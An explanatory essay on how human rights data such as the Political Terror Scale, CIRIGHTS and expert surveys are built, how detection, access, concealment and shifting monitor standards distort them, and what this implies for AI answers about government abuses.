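# What human rights measurement implies for AI answers about government abuses

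## The claims people ask about and the data behind them

Human rights measurement turns evidence about how governments treat people into grades, counts and estimates that others can check and compare. Scholars in political science, law and sociology have led this work since the 1980s. Most of it concerns physical integrity rights, which are people's rights not to be killed, tortured, forcibly disappeared or imprisoned for political reasons by the state. People now ask AI models about these abuses.

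An ordinary question of this sort is "Does this government torture prisoners?" It looks as if yes or no would do. A full answer can contain six different kinds of claim:

- that an act occurred, so that somebody in custody really did suffer torture
- that the state is responsible, because its agents did it, ordered it or let it happen
- how many victims there were
- how the country compares with others
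- whether things are improving
- what the acts are in law, for instance torture under the UN Convention against Torture or some lesser form of ill-treatment

Evidence for one of these claims can be strong where evidence for another is thin. The following cases come from the US State Department's reports on 2019, and Haschke (2025) uses them as worked examples in *The Political Terror Scale (PTS) Codebook*. In Chad, police arrested Yaya Awad for allegedly stealing a motorcycle and beat him to death. The report includes his name, the date and the police station, so the act and the state's responsibility are about as clear as they get, but one case can't establish a total or a trend. In Turkey, the Human Rights Association received 840 complaints of abuse by security forces in eleven months, 422 of them alleging torture and inhuman treatment. These are complaints to one organisation, some may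 be unfounded, and many victims never complain. In Uzbekistan, activists reported that physical abuse of political and religious detainees had somewhat decreased, which is a claim about a trend without a figure. Saudi Arabia had executed 177 people by November 11 of that year, 77 of them for drug offences. There is little disagreement about the act, the responsible party or the number in that case, and the dispute is over law.

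Readers tend to take a bare "yes" as confirming all six claims. They may well conclude that torture is common, that it is policy and that it is worse there than elsewhere, when the evidence shows only that police killed one man.

### Four families of data

Most of the evidence starts with monitors, the organisations that document abuses, such as Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, UN bodies and the State Department. Their reports are narratives that mostly use words rather than numbers to convey how common an abuse is, so they are poorly suited to ranking countries. Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights* (2026), which covers 2025, warns that a country's absence does not imply that no violations took place there, and that the length of an entry is no basis for comparison. The State Department does not rank countries either, according to the Congressional Research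 Service briefing *Global Human Rights* (2025). US law restricts aid to governments with "a consistent pattern of gross violations" of human rights, but the department's reports have never stated which governments, if any, meet that test.

The State Department is an unusual monitor because it is part of a government. Embassy officers write the first drafts, and staff in Washington edit them. The department publishes no report on the United States, so any dataset that relies only on its reports omits the country. Politics can also influence the reports. The edition covering 2024 dropped its dedicated discussions of several rights, including fair trials, privacy and freedom of movement. Human rights organisations also objected that some countries received markedly different assessments because of their relations with the Trump administration. A department spokesperson defended the reports but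 declined to discuss particular countries. The dropped topics lie mostly outside physical integrity, but favouritism, if the charge is right, could affect any part of a report.

A standards-based score is a grade that coders give a country for one year by applying fixed rules to monitors' reports. The Political Terror Scale (PTS), which a team led from the University of North Carolina Asheville produces, covers 1976 onwards. It adapts five levels from a scale that the organisation Freedom House published in 1980:

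| Level | Conditions the report describes |
|---|---|
| 1 | Secure rule of law; no imprisonment for opinions; torture rare or exceptional; political murder extremely rare |
| 2 | Some imprisonment for nonviolent political activity, affecting few people; torture and beatings exceptional; political murder rare |
| 3 | Extensive political imprisonment, now or recently; political murder and brutality may be common; unlimited detention for political views |
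| 4 | Violations affect large numbers; murder, disappearance and torture are common, mainly for people active in politics or ideas |
| 5 | Terror extends to the whole population; leaders put no limits on their means |

At least two coders read each report separately, and their scores match in about 80% of cases. They must ignore whatever else they know about the country. If they hesitate between two levels, they give the lower, more favourable one. They weigh the type of abuse, its frequency and the share of the population exposed to it. Since few reports give exact numbers, coders infer frequency from the monitors' wording. Haschke ranks the terms from least to most frequent: none, "rare" or "isolated", "reports of" or "some", "common" or "routinely", and "widespread" or "systematic". The Political Terror Scale's *Documentation* also separates the last two, treating "systematic" torture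 as more serious than "widespread" torture. An AI model that turns "there were reports of torture" into "torture is widespread" raises the claim two steps in Haschke's ranking.

The Political Terror Scale (PTS) project scores each monitor's report separately, so a country can have three PTS scores for one year. For 2024, the project's team placed 32.8% of 198 State Department reports at Level 1, compared with 20.9% of 153 from Amnesty and 6.7% of 104 from Human Rights Watch. Part of that gap is probably due to coverage, since Human Rights Watch reports on about half as many places as the State Department and presumably leaves out many with little abuse. The project's *Frequently Asked Questions* advises researchers to be cautious about averaging the scores and preferably to choose the report that suits their purpose. If an answer cites "the PTS score" without naming the monitor, the reader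 can't tell which score it means.

PTS coders also deliberately exclude several kinds of harm. They count only violence by state agents and those acting for them or with their consent, so killings by insurgents or gangs do not affect the score. They leave out executions and corporal punishment that follow legal proceedings they assume meet international standards. They also leave out hunger and disease in prisons, unless officials deliberately withhold food or care, and generally exclude what a state does outside its own borders. The UN's humanitarian office reported that Israeli forces killed 132 Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza in 2019, but the codebook's rules exclude 99 of those deaths from Israel's score.

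The Political Terror Scale's *Boundaries, Borders, and Front Lines* says that the project grades reports, and that people commonly mistake these scores for grades of countries. A 5 means that a monitor wrote a devastating report, and a 1 means that the monitor reported no abuses, which doesn't prove that none occurred. The essay also acknowledges an inconsistency in Israel's scores, which include the Occupied Territories up to 2015 but not from 2016. A chart that runs across those years therefore mixes two different units under one name.

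The PTS has a more basic limitation for the question about prisoners. It gives one grade for killing, torture, disappearance and detention together, so a Level 3 does not show how much of the abuse is torture. The Cingranelli and Richards (CIRI) project, which covered 1981 to 2011, and its successor CIRIGHTS grade each right separately. A score of 0 means widespread violations, 1 means some violations and 2 means full protection (Mark, Filippov and Cingranelli, *CIRIGHTS*, 2024), so higher is better, the reverse of the PTS. According to the Geneva Academy's *CIRIGHTS Dataset*, scorers at the University of Rhode Island, Binghamton University and the University of Connecticut work mostly from State Department reports and, for some rights, also use Amnesty's.

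CIRIGHTS also adds the grades for disappearance, extrajudicial killing, political imprisonment and torture into an index from 0 to 8, so countries with different records can get the same total. A country with widespread torture and full protection of the other three rights gets 0 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. A country with some torture, some extrajudicial killings and neither of the other abuses gets 1 + 1 + 2 + 2, which is also 6. The first case is plausible because Mark and colleagues find that the right to be free from torture is among the least respected of all the rights they score, while the rights against the other three abuses are on average among the most respected. The torture grade is therefore the one to use for a question about torture.

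CIRIGHTS grades states instead of counting violations because, its makers say, monitors' annual reports almost never contain counts. It cannot show whether police treat one ethnic group worse than another. It also holds every state to the same standard regardless of population, whereas PTS coders consider the proportion of people affected. With equal rates of abuse per head, a very large country will have many more incidents than a small one and may get a worse CIRIGHTS grade for that reason alone. Neither approach is wrong, but they can lead to different answers about which country is worse. Cingranelli and Richards (2010), in *The Cingranelli and Richards (CIRI) Human Rights Data Project*, argued that their physical integrity index was more valid than the PTS, partly because users can separate it into its components and repeat the coding. They were defending their own product, but the index's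 design does let users separate the components.

Expert surveys ask people who know the country instead of relying on published reports. The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) typically has about five experts rate each country and year from 0 to 4 on questions such as freedom from political killings. Our World in Data describes V-Dem's physical integrity index as covering political killings and torture by the government, so the index leaves out political imprisonment. The Human Rights Measurement Initiative (HRMI) has surveyed human rights lawyers, researchers for human rights organisations and others since 2017. K. Chad Clay, one of its founders, argued in an article republished by Columbia Gorge News (2026) that public reports cannot cover every violation such people know about, especially under secretive or repressive governments. That is plausible, and it is the main reason to use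 a survey. However, readers cannot look up the sentence behind a survey grade, as they can with the PTS. HRMI's survey also covers only 62 countries.

The choice between a survey and a score can change the substance of an answer. HRMI's experts marked the United States down on extrajudicial killing for 2025 partly because of airstrikes on boats in the Pacific and Caribbean, which killed at least 123 people that year. Those deaths would not count under the PTS's territorial rule, although the PTS team has not always applied it strictly and has written that it could not simply ignore Guantanamo. Two models could therefore rely on respectable datasets and give opposite answers about whether the US record on killings had worsened.

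Event datasets list individual incidents, with the date, place, actors and often the number of deaths. Coders compile them mainly from news and local reports. The best known come from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) at Uppsala University and from Armed Conflict Location & Event Data (ACLED). UCDP's event data include only incidents in which organised violence killed at least one person, while ACLED also includes protests and attacks in which nobody dies. Both are useful for finding out where and when people died in a conflict, but they are much weaker on abuse in prisons. A list of deaths leaves out prisoners who survive torture, and news outlets seldom report beatings in cells.

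### How a language model comes by an answer

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers first train it on a large collection of writing, which is likely to include monitors' reports, news stories about those reports, government denials, encyclopedia articles and a lot of argument. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its predictions fit this text, but it does not build a record of sources for each country and year. A model can therefore produce the sentence "the police use torture" fluently even though training did not track whether the claim came from one death in 2019 or from twenty years of findings.

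Developers then tune the model. People or other models rate sample answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Much of a model's manner comes from this stage, including how often it declines a political question or adds "reportedly".

Many products also run a live search and give the model the pages they find before it answers. Search helps with dates, which are a problem because scores lag behind events. The PTS scores for 2024 came out in September 2025, and the CIRIGHTS scores that Mark and colleagues described in 2024 ended in 2021. A question in the present tense nearly always gets an answer about an earlier year, whether or not it states the year. But search also makes the answer depend on which pages it returns and what language they are in.

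### Confidence and fairness

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often claims made with that confidence are true. If a model labels a hundred claims about abuses "90% likely", about ninety should be true. If only sixty are, the model is overconfident, and if all hundred are, it is underconfident. The same applies to words such as "probably", if someone has roughly defined them.

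A hedge is wording that lowers the stated confidence of a claim, such as "may have tortured", or attributes it to someone else, such as "according to Amnesty International". Attribution can be good practice because it tells the reader where to look, but it can also make a well-documented fact sound like one party's opinion.

Even-handedness means giving equally supported claims equal confidence, whichever government they concern. In the Political Terror Scale team's 2024 scores, the Amnesty, Human Rights Watch and State Department reports received 5, 4 and 5 for Russia, and 1, 2 and 2 for Ukraine, excluding the areas under Russian occupation. A model that wrote "the government faces allegations of abuse" about both countries would favor the Russian government by describing very different evidence in the same words.

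The opposite mistake is to let a country's general reputation settle each claim. The State Department's report on Denmark for 2019 cited findings by the Danish Institute for Human Rights that prisons were using pepper spray and batons more often and that prolonged solitary confinement as punishment had risen steeply. Denmark's good record is no reason to hedge those findings more than similar findings, from an equally reliable source, about a government with a bad record. The claim that such confinement amounts to torture needs separate support.

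An AI answer is therefore the last step in a chain. Someone commits an abuse, often while trying to hide it. A witness, a doctor or a court may record it. A monitor turns the records it can find into a report, coders turn reports into scores or counts, and statisticians may combine several of those into an estimate. The model then summarizes some mixture of these in a few sentences. People at each step work mostly with what the previous step produced, and they can rarely check it. PTS coders, for example, score every report as if it were accurate and complete.

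## How abuses enter or escape the record

No monitor's report is complete, and the share of abuses that goes missing differs from country to country. One line of arithmetic describes the problem:

recorded abuses = (true abuses × detection probability) + false reports

The detection probability is the chance that an abuse enters the public record. Nobody can observe it directly, because that would require a complete list of abuses to compare with the record. A record of 300 cases could come from 300 abuses if monitors documented every one, or from 30,000 if they documented one in a hundred.

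Suppose State A commits 1,000 abuses in a year and 60% come to light, while State B commits 5,000 and only 5% come to light. If there are no false reports, the record holds 600 cases for State A and 250 for State B. Judged by recorded cases, State A looks more than twice as abusive as State B, even though State B committed five times as many abuses.

The same thing can happen within one country over time. Suppose abuses fall from 1,000 to 800 while detection rises from 30% to 60%, perhaps because the government has let monitors into its prisons. Recorded cases rise from 300 to 480, a 60% increase, even though abuse has fallen by a fifth. With the same fall in abuse, recorded cases would rise if detection reached any level above 37.5%. This is an information effect, a change in recorded abuse caused by better or worse information rather than by a change in conduct.

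If detection were low but equal everywhere, the totals would be wrong but the rankings would not change. Uneven detection can distort the rankings too, and researchers have found several causes of it.

### More monitors, more recorded abuse

Many more people monitor human rights abuses now than in the 1970s. *Information Effects and Human Rights Data* (Clark and Sikkink 2010), a draft of an article published in 2013, gives some figures. In the early 1970s, one person at the US State Department was responsible for human rights. The department had 20 professional human rights posts by the end of the Carter administration and more than 100 human rights staff by the end of the Clinton administration. Amnesty International's staff grew from 40 in 1976 to 150 in 1981. Local groups supply much of the information both organisations publish, and the number of domestic human rights organisations in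 Latin America rose from 220 in 1981 to 550 in 1990.

As activists document more abuses, and more kinds of abuse, a country can seem to be getting worse simply because outsiders know more about it. Keck and Sikkink called this the "information paradox" in 1998.

Clark and Sikkink tested whether this affects the scores scholars use by checking whether countries with longer entries got worse scores than equally abusive countries with shorter ones. Since nobody knows the true level of abuse, they used the other monitor's score as a stand-in. An extra 1,000 words in an Amnesty entry was associated with a PTS score about a third of a level worse, and the average Latin American entry had 1,174 words. The effect was far smaller for State Department reports. Their Latin American entries grew by about 344 words a year from 1981 to 2006, and 25 years of such growth would worsen a score by only about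 an eighth of a level. The effect could build up, though, because each year's score also depends on the previous year's.

Clark and Sikkink call the effects mild to moderate, which seems fair. The stand-in is imperfect, since better information probably affects both monitors. David Richards, who helped create the CIRI scores, disputed Clark and Sikkink's treatment of word counts and their use of Latin American cases, and presented global averages of the CIRI data. They replied in *Response to David L. Richards* (2016).

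Brazil is their most striking case. A military regime ruled the country until 1985, and an official commission later found that state killings and disappearances of political opponents peaked between 1971 and 1974, became rare after 1979 and stopped after the transition. Yet Brazil's PTS scores, on which higher is worse, worsened after the regime ended, averaging 3 for the 1970s and 1980s, 4 for the 1990s and 3.9 for the 2000s. Amnesty's report for 1976, which mentioned 800 political prisoners, 23 disappeared people and systematic torture, received a 3.

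Brazil's human rights scores worsened after democracy returned, partly because monitors widened what they counted as abuse. Detection matters too. By the late 1980s, local organisations were documenting police killings and beatings of criminal suspects, most of them poor. Clark and Sikkink think it quite possible that the police were just as violent under the generals and that nobody wrote it down. The evidence can't settle this. In its 1987 entry, the State Department said the beatings and killings were "not new" but apparently becoming more frequent, while also crediting local groups and the press with drawing attention to them. An AI model that answers "Brazil's record worsened after democracy returned" is therefore wrong to treat the worse scores as proof that the government behaved worse.

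### Openness and access

Amnesty and the State Department both describe recurring allegations of torture and ill-treatment by Swedish security forces, though few people associate Sweden with either. In *Ill Treatment and Torture in Sweden*, Eck and Fariss (2018) explain these reports by the openness of the country's institutions. Monitors have far better access in some countries than in others, so they can learn of abuses in Sweden that they would never hear about in a closed state. Eck and Fariss therefore warn against comparing countries by the reports about them. A count of allegations from Sweden measures something different from a count from a country that bars monitors from its prisons. Because the argument is based on one case, it does not show how large the distortion is worldwide. It also does not make the Swedish allegations untrue or trivial.

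*Silencing Their Critics*, which combines data on many countries with evidence from Egypt, finds that international organisations criticise a government more when it imposes a few restrictions on local civil society, because local groups mobilise against the restrictions and find new ways to get information abroad. Once a government imposes many types of restriction, these groups can no longer adapt, and international criticism falls. A government that goes from a few restrictions to many may therefore look better in the public record while its conduct gets worse.

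Expert surveys face the same obstacle. Most of the Human Rights Measurement Initiative's respondents live in the country they rate, and the initiative has no ratings for Russia or Iran.

Whether abuse enters the record also depends on the method. Beatings leave marks that a doctor can photograph, but some other methods of torture leave none. In *Torture and the limits of democratic institutions*, Conrad, Hill and Moore (2018) separated Amnesty's allegations of scarring torture from those of "clean" torture. They argue that leaders who face powerful courts want to be able to deny abuse, so they use more clean torture. Their statistical model assumes that some torture goes unreported and lets that share vary. If they are right, powerful courts can make torture harder to detect without ending it, and a fall in documented injuries is weak evidence that torture has stopped.

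Sometimes information about abuses exists, but a monitor doesn't publish it. In its report on Guatemala for 1982, the State Department described a "marked decrease in killings and disappearances" in the cities and said the army's conduct had improved by late in the year. Truth commission data later showed that state killings and disappearances that year were the highest reported for any country in the hemisphere. The US government had evidence of abuses at the time, including a CIA cable, quoted by Clark and Sikkink, which reported that commanders had instructions to destroy villages that cooperated with the guerrillas. But the Reagan administration wanted better relations with Guatemala, and embassies were under pressure to fit their reporting to policy.

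Even later investigations recorded only some of the abuses. Guatemala's UN-sponsored commission documented 23,671 arbitrary executions and 6,159 disappearances, together about 15% of the 200,000 deaths that may have occurred.

### Where monitors choose to look

Monitors also have limited money and staff, so they have to choose which countries to focus on. Ron, Ramos and Rodgers (2005), in *Transnational Information Politics*, examined these choices at Amnesty between 1986 and 2000. They counted 10,075 background reports and 3,208 press releases, related these counts to conditions in 148 countries, and drew on 68 interviews with staff at Amnesty and Human Rights Watch.

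Turkey had the most background reports, with 394, followed by the Soviet Union and Russia, China, the United States, and Israel and the Occupied Territories. The United States had the most press releases, with 136. Neither list of most-covered countries includes North Korea, which had the worst possible average PTS score over the period, or Afghanistan, Somalia or Myanmar, which also had some of the worst scores. Of the ten countries with the deadliest armed conflicts, only Rwanda appears on either list.

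With the previous year's output and the other factors held constant, a PTS score one level worse still went with about 25% more background reports and 80% more press releases. But wealth also mattered for press releases. An economy a hundred times larger went with about 80% more of them, roughly as much as a full level of the scale. One more article on a country's abuses in each of *The Economist* and *Newsweek* went with about 24% more press releases, though the influence runs in both directions because Amnesty's releases also prompt news stories.

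US military aid was associated with slightly more background reports, though Ron and colleagues advise caution because other statistical methods gave different results. They did not find that countries with more local organisations got more coverage, although they had expected this.

Some of Amnesty's staff made these choices because they thought that powerful countries set an example for the rest, and others wanted to show critics in poorer countries that Amnesty also investigated rich ones. Publicity about a well-known country can also raise money for work on an obscure one. These reasons are sensible for a campaigning organisation, but the resulting choices make the volume of its output a poor measure of abuse. One staff member said that work on Afghanistan shrank when the Western media left.

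It isn't clear how far this distorts the standard scores. Coders use annual reports, which follow a common format, and Clark and Sikkink expect the choice of targets to affect these reports less than press releases. Language models are also trained on press releases and news stories, so the skew probably affects them more. A model's training data could include a hundred detailed cases from the United States and very few from Burundi, and the difference would be weak evidence of which government is worse.

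### When governments choose what to hide

So far detection has depended mainly on monitors, but governments also adjust what they do, and how visibly they do it, to what they expect people to see. *Revealed and Concealed Repression* (Titova, Canen and colleagues, 2025, since revised) models that choice.

In the model, activists first decide whether to organise. If they do, the regime can concede, repress them openly, or repress them and hide it at a cost. The public sees concessions and open repression, but it sees nothing if the regime hides the repression or if no activists organised. The public then decides whether to protest, and a protest succeeds only if activists have organised and the regime has not conceded.

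Open repression therefore carries a risk for the regime, because it reveals to the public that a movement exists. In the model, the public is also unsure whether the activists are "good", meaning their success would help the public, or "bad", meaning it would harm the public. The regime is assumed to lose less by conceding to good activists.

The outcome depends on the cost of concealment. When hiding is cheap enough, the regime represses all organised activists and hides it. When hiding is too expensive, it openly represses all the bad activists, but only some of the good ones, and concedes to the rest. Write γ for the probability that activists organise, q for the share who are good, H for the probability that hiding is cheap enough, and κ for the rate of open repression of good activists relative to bad ones. Then:

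concealed repression = γH

revealed repression = γ(1 − H)(1 − q + κq)

Take γ = 0.5, q = 0.6 and κ = 0.5, and let H rise from 0.2 to 0.6 because the regime has gained control of the media:

| | H = 0.2 | H = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Revealed repression | 28% | 14% |
| Concealed repression | 10% | 30% |
| Total repression | 38% | 44% |
| Concessions | 12% | 6% |

Revealed repression halves while total repression rises. Some of the hidden repression replaces open repression, and the rest replaces concessions, because a regime that can repress quietly has less reason to make them. This example holds γ fixed. In the full model activists also respond, and the two measures still move in opposite directions in simulations by Titova and colleagues.

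The model also covers deterrence. People who expect to be arrested may never organise, which leaves the regime with nobody to arrest. A year with few political prisoners can therefore result from either tolerance of dissent or fear of arrest.

Titova and colleagues use Brazil's military regime from 1964 to 1979 as evidence that hidden and open repression can move in opposite directions. They measure hidden repression by the number of political killings each year in the National Truth Commission's 2014 final report, and open repression by the share of submitted books by Brazilian authors that censors banned. The correlation is −0.45, so years with more hidden killings tended to have less open censorship. This fits their model but is a weak test of it, because there are only 16 years of data and the result is significant only at the 10% level. Banning a book is also a very different act from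 killing a prisoner, so the correlation doesn't show that the regime switched between open and secret killing.

Titova and colleagues then use the model to estimate repression that nobody can see. Their index R runs from 0 to 1 and covers revealed repression, concealed repression and deterrence:

R = 1 − [(q − q′) / (1 − q)] × revealed repression

Here q is the public's belief that the activists are good before it sees repression, and q′ is that belief afterwards. Titova and colleagues applied the formula to Russia for each month from 2020 to 2025. They took beliefs from the state-linked pollster VCIOM, which asks people how far they approve of "the opposition" on a scale from 0 to 100. They measured revealed repression as the share of days in the month on which the event dataset ACLED recorded state forces attacking civilians. That share tended to rise over the period but stayed below 50%.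 R stayed close to its maximum throughout, which they read as a sign that Russia repressed about as much in 2020 as in 2024 but hid more of it in 2020.

This reading depends heavily on the formula. If approval of the opposition falls from 30% to 28% in a month with incidents on 40% of days, R is 1 − (0.02 / 0.70) × 0.4, or about 0.99. Approval would have to fall steeply for R to move far from 1. If nobody observes any repression, R is exactly 1, even in a country whose government represses no one. The model excludes such a country by assuming that the regime represses openly at least some of the time. The high values for Russia may well be right, but they come more from the model's structure than from the Russian data.

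The method also asks a lot of opinion surveys under dictatorship:

- People have to tell a pollster with ties to the regime what they really think of its opponents.
- Approval of "the opposition" has to stand for a belief that its success would benefit the public.
- A change in approval from one month to the next has to come from seeing repression, and not from propaganda, a war or the price of food.

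If frightened respondents hide their support for the opposition after a crackdown, q′ looks too low, the formula subtracts too much, and the index, R, comes out too low just when fear is greatest. Titova and colleagues point to survey techniques that reduce the problem and to research suggesting that people in such countries falsify their answers less than many scholars assume. They call the Russian estimates a proof of concept, so an AI answer should not cite them as a measurement of how much repression Russia hides. The general result, that visible repression can fall while total repression rises, is more useful.

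### What silence is worth

People often ask about a country or a prison for which no reports exist. Silence is evidence, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives its weight. Let p be the probability of abuse before anyone checks the record, and d the chance that monitors would have reported abuse if it had happened. If false reports never occur, then:

probability of abuse, given no reports = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

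Start from even odds, so p is 50%. If monitors would catch the abuse nine times in ten, silence lowers the probability to 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9%. If they would catch it only one time in five, silence lowers it to 0.40 / 0.90, or about 44%, which is hardly a change. The starting point matters too:

| Probability before checking | After silence, if monitors catch 90% | After silence, if monitors catch 20% |
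|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 8% |
| 50% | 9% | 44% |
| 90% | 47% | 88% |

If a police force has tortured detainees for decades and monitors have just lost access to its cells, the bottom right figure applies. A model that answers "there are no reports of torture" leads most readers to assume something closer to the top left figure. That answer can be true and still mislead unless it includes who was in a position to report torture.

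The chance of at least one report, d, depends on how many abuses there were. If monitors have a 5% chance of catching each incident, independently of the others, they will miss a single incident 95% of the time, but they will miss all of 50 incidents only about 8% of the time. A lack of reports is therefore much stronger evidence against widespread abuse than against an isolated case.

That only works if the chances are independent, and in closed places they usually aren't. A government that keeps every lawyer, doctor and relative out of a prison hides all 50 incidents at once. A model needs some evidence that monitors had access and that witnesses could speak before treating a lack of reports as reassuring.

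### False reports

Monitors can also record abuses that never happened or exaggerate real ones. They have motives to do so, because dramatic allegations attract press coverage and donations and may push a foreign government to act. But their influence depends on people believing them, which gives them a strong motive to be accurate.

Hill, Moore and Mukherjee (2013), in *Information Politics Versus Organizational Incentives*, asked when Amnesty is more likely to exaggerate. They argued that heavy news coverage pressures it to comment even when its information is poor, and that it gets better information where there are more domestic human rights groups. Because exaggeration can't be observed directly, they used a statistical model to estimate its probability from the pattern of allegations. The results supported both arguments and suggested that Amnesty rarely exaggerates. OpenGlobalRights'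 *Quantitative data in human rights* similarly says that such organisations would rather leave out an allegation than have to correct it later. That caution limits false reports, but it also means that monitors leave out some true cases they can't confirm.

In 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, Amnesty International made a rare error. It at first supported an invented story that Iraqi soldiers had taken babies out of hospital incubators and left them to die. SourceWatch's *Talk:Amnesty International* carries an account by a member of Amnesty's US board, who recalled urging the London office to publish at least a list of errors with its report, which the office refused to do. The board member blamed Kuwaiti propaganda by the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, and said that several US senators who voted for war cited the report as an influence. This account comes from someone who lost an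 internal argument, so its details need caution. But the case fits the conditions that Hill and colleagues describe, because news interest was intense and few independent groups in occupied Kuwait could have checked the claim.

Accounts of real abuses can also include false details. *Dueling incentives*, a study of advocacy about sexual violence in Liberia's civil war, shows that two frequently cited "facts" about rape there are inaccurate. Correcting such a number changes the estimate of how many rapes occurred, but the evidence that rapes occurred has to be assessed separately.

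Bayes' rule applies to reports as well as to silence. Suppose that a real abuse would produce a report half the time, and that a false report would appear 5% of the time when there was none. From even odds, one report raises the probability of abuse to 0.50 / 0.55, or about 91%. A second report raises it to about 99% if its source investigated independently, but leaves it at 91% if it merely repeats the first.

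The incubator story shows why this matters for AI models. A search may return a news article, a politician's speech and a monitor's report that all rest on one witness, and a model that counts pages will treat them as three confirmations. The only way to know how many independent sources there are is to trace each account back to the original testimony. Official denials need the same check, since ten outlets quoting one ministry's spokesperson are also a single source.

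## How monitors' standards change

Monitors might ignore a police beating in 1975 and report a similar one in 2005, even with equally good information about both, because their standard of accountability had changed. In *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, Fariss (2014) defines this standard as the expectations that monitors use to hold states responsible for repression. Fariss argues that it has become stricter since the 1970s because monitors look harder for abuse, look in more places and classify more acts as abuse.

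Monitors are more likely to detect abuses when they look harder or in more places. Reclassification can change the record without any new information, because monitors start to count acts as violations that they previously would not have. Fariss gives two reasons for this. Analysts judge a government's record against what is normal at the time, so they expect more as the world average improves. Campaigning organisations also keep pressing a government for further reforms after it has stopped its worst abuses.

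Suppose a police force kills 10 detainees and beats 200 in one year, and monitors report only the killings. Twenty years later, the force kills 2 and beats 150, and monitors report both. The number of recorded abuses rises from 10 to 152, even though killings have fallen by 80% and beatings by 25%.

The abuses a monitor reports depend on its focus. In the 1960s and 1970s Amnesty International concentrated on political prisoners, so it did not report killings outside prisons. Guatemalan state agents often made opponents disappear in those years, but Amnesty did not document the practice until 1976. The lack of earlier Amnesty reports is therefore no evidence that disappearances were rare there.

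Courts have raised their standards too. In *Selmouni v. France* (1999), a case about police violence against a man in custody, the European Court of Human Rights wrote that acts it had once classed as inhuman and degrading treatment "could be classified differently in future", meaning as torture, because human rights protection now required an "increasingly high standard". Two courts ruling decades apart could therefore agree on what police officers did, and only the later one might call it torture.

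Fariss also compares three State Department reports on Guatemala with the torture grades that CIRI coders gave the country for those years:

| | 1981 | 1991 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of torture section, in words | 329 | 562 | 3,669 |
| Length of whole report, in words | 3,930 | 5,768 | 32,064 |
| CIRI torture grade | 0 (frequent) | 1 (some) | 0 (frequent) |

Between 1991 and 2001 the torture section became six and a half times as long, and the grade got worse. Guatemala's civil war had ended in 1996, so a real increase in torture seems less likely, though possible. Fariss suggests that the department may have had more information, more local groups may have been working in the country, or the standard may have risen. Three reports aren't enough to tell which of these mattered. Length alone is also an unreliable measure, since 329 words in the 1981 report were enough for the worst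 grade.

Monitors do not rewrite old reports when new evidence emerges or expectations change, so Fariss considers the reports more useful for comparing countries in the same year than for comparing one country across decades. Unequal access, as in the Swedish case, limits even same-year comparisons.

### Testing the reports and the coders

Scores could have become harsher because monitors changed what they write or because coders changed how they grade it. Political scientists working with the Political Terror Scale project tested both explanations.

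They trained 29 text classifiers, programs that learn which words and phrases tend to go with which grade. They trained each one separately on 26 overlapping ten-year windows of reports, from 1977–86 to 2002–11, and had each version grade reports on 2012 to 2016. Accuracy rose by 20% to 30% between the earliest windows and the latest, or about 190 to 280 more correct grades. If the link between words and grades had stayed the same, training on the 1980s would have worked as well as training on the 2000s. The versions trained on early reports also gave milder grades than the human coders had given.

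This could happen because newer reports describe practices that older ones rarely mentioned, such as forcing prisoners to hold painful positions. A program trained on reports from the 1980s has not learned that such phrases go with bad grades, so it treats them as unimportant, while a human coder counts them as abuse. That pattern would fit either a stricter standard or a change in vocabulary, with monitors using new words for acts they had always reported. The researchers doubt that style explains the result, because these are official reports with a stable format. But their programs were given only text and grades, so the test can't show whether the same conduct now gets a worse report.

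To check the coders, the researchers ran an experiment in 2016. While the coders were grading the State Department's reports on 2015, the researchers mixed in about 200 reports on 2005 after removing dates and other clues to the year. The coders knew about the experiment but not its purpose. Three people read each report, and nobody received two on the same country.

More than two thirds of the 2005 reports got the same grade as they had in 2006. Of the rest, 21 got a worse grade and 38 a better one, and the difference between the two averages was not statistically significant. If coders were equally likely to move a grade up or down, a split as uneven as 21 to 38 would occur only about 4% of the time, so there may have been a slight drift towards leniency. Such a drift would make scores milder over time, so it can't explain why they became harsher.

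The researchers conclude by elimination that the change most likely came from the monitors. Their experiment compared only the coders of 2006 with those of 2016, so it could not detect any earlier shift in coders' habits. They had considered using reports from the 1980s or 1990s but expected coders to recognise them from their style and references to the Cold War.

The experiment also shows that a single grade depends partly on chance. Almost 60 of about 200 reports changed grade when other people read the same text. A one-level gap between two countries is therefore weak grounds for an AI model to call one of them worse.

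### Which rights the shift affects

The researchers repeated the classifier test on CIRI's separate grades. Accuracy rose by 25% to 40% for torture and political imprisonment but hardly changed for extrajudicial killings and disappearances. Over the same decades, the reports' sections on torture and arbitrary arrest gained many subcategories, while those on killings and disappearances gained few or none. This makes sense because monitors have less room to reinterpret a death than a rough interrogation.

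Fariss's earlier statistical model, which compares the scores with records of mass killing, indicated that the standard had changed for torture, killings and disappearances but not for political imprisonment. The results of the two analyses match only for torture. A worse torture score is therefore not enough to support a claim that a government tortures more than it did thirty years ago. For killings and disappearances the evidence conflicts, so comparisons of scores over long periods may or may not be sound.

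Monitors also judge more kinds of conduct than they once did. Park, Greene and Colaresi (2020), in *Human Rights are (Increasingly) Plural*, used machine learning to reconstruct the hierarchy of rights in State Department and Amnesty reports from 1977 to 2016 and in Human Rights Watch press releases from 1997 to 2016. In such a hierarchy, torture falls under physical integrity and can have narrower topics under it. They found that the hierarchy changed dramatically and that monitors drew finer distinctions over time. Their estimate of how much information was available, based on satellite imagery, camera phones, social media and internet access, predicted later changes in the hierarchy better than the other explanations they tried.

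A growing list of rights can distort a comparison even if monitors judge each right as before. For example, a report on 1980 might cover three rights and describe violations of two. The report on 2010 might cover nine rights and describe violations of four, only one of which is among the original three. The number of violated rights has doubled, but the government has violated fewer of the rights that both reports cover.

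Park and colleagues also checked whether the State Department's language had become harsher. A simple count of positive and negative words showed it becoming very slightly more negative, mostly by 1985, but a more accurate classifier showed no such trend. This doesn't settle whether standards rose, because the average tone would stay flat if conduct and standards had both stayed the same or if conduct had improved while standards rose at the same pace.

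In some years monitors discussed physical integrity abuses outside the sections meant for them, for example under political rights. A person or an AI model with a search tool can miss these abuses by searching only the torture section of an old report.

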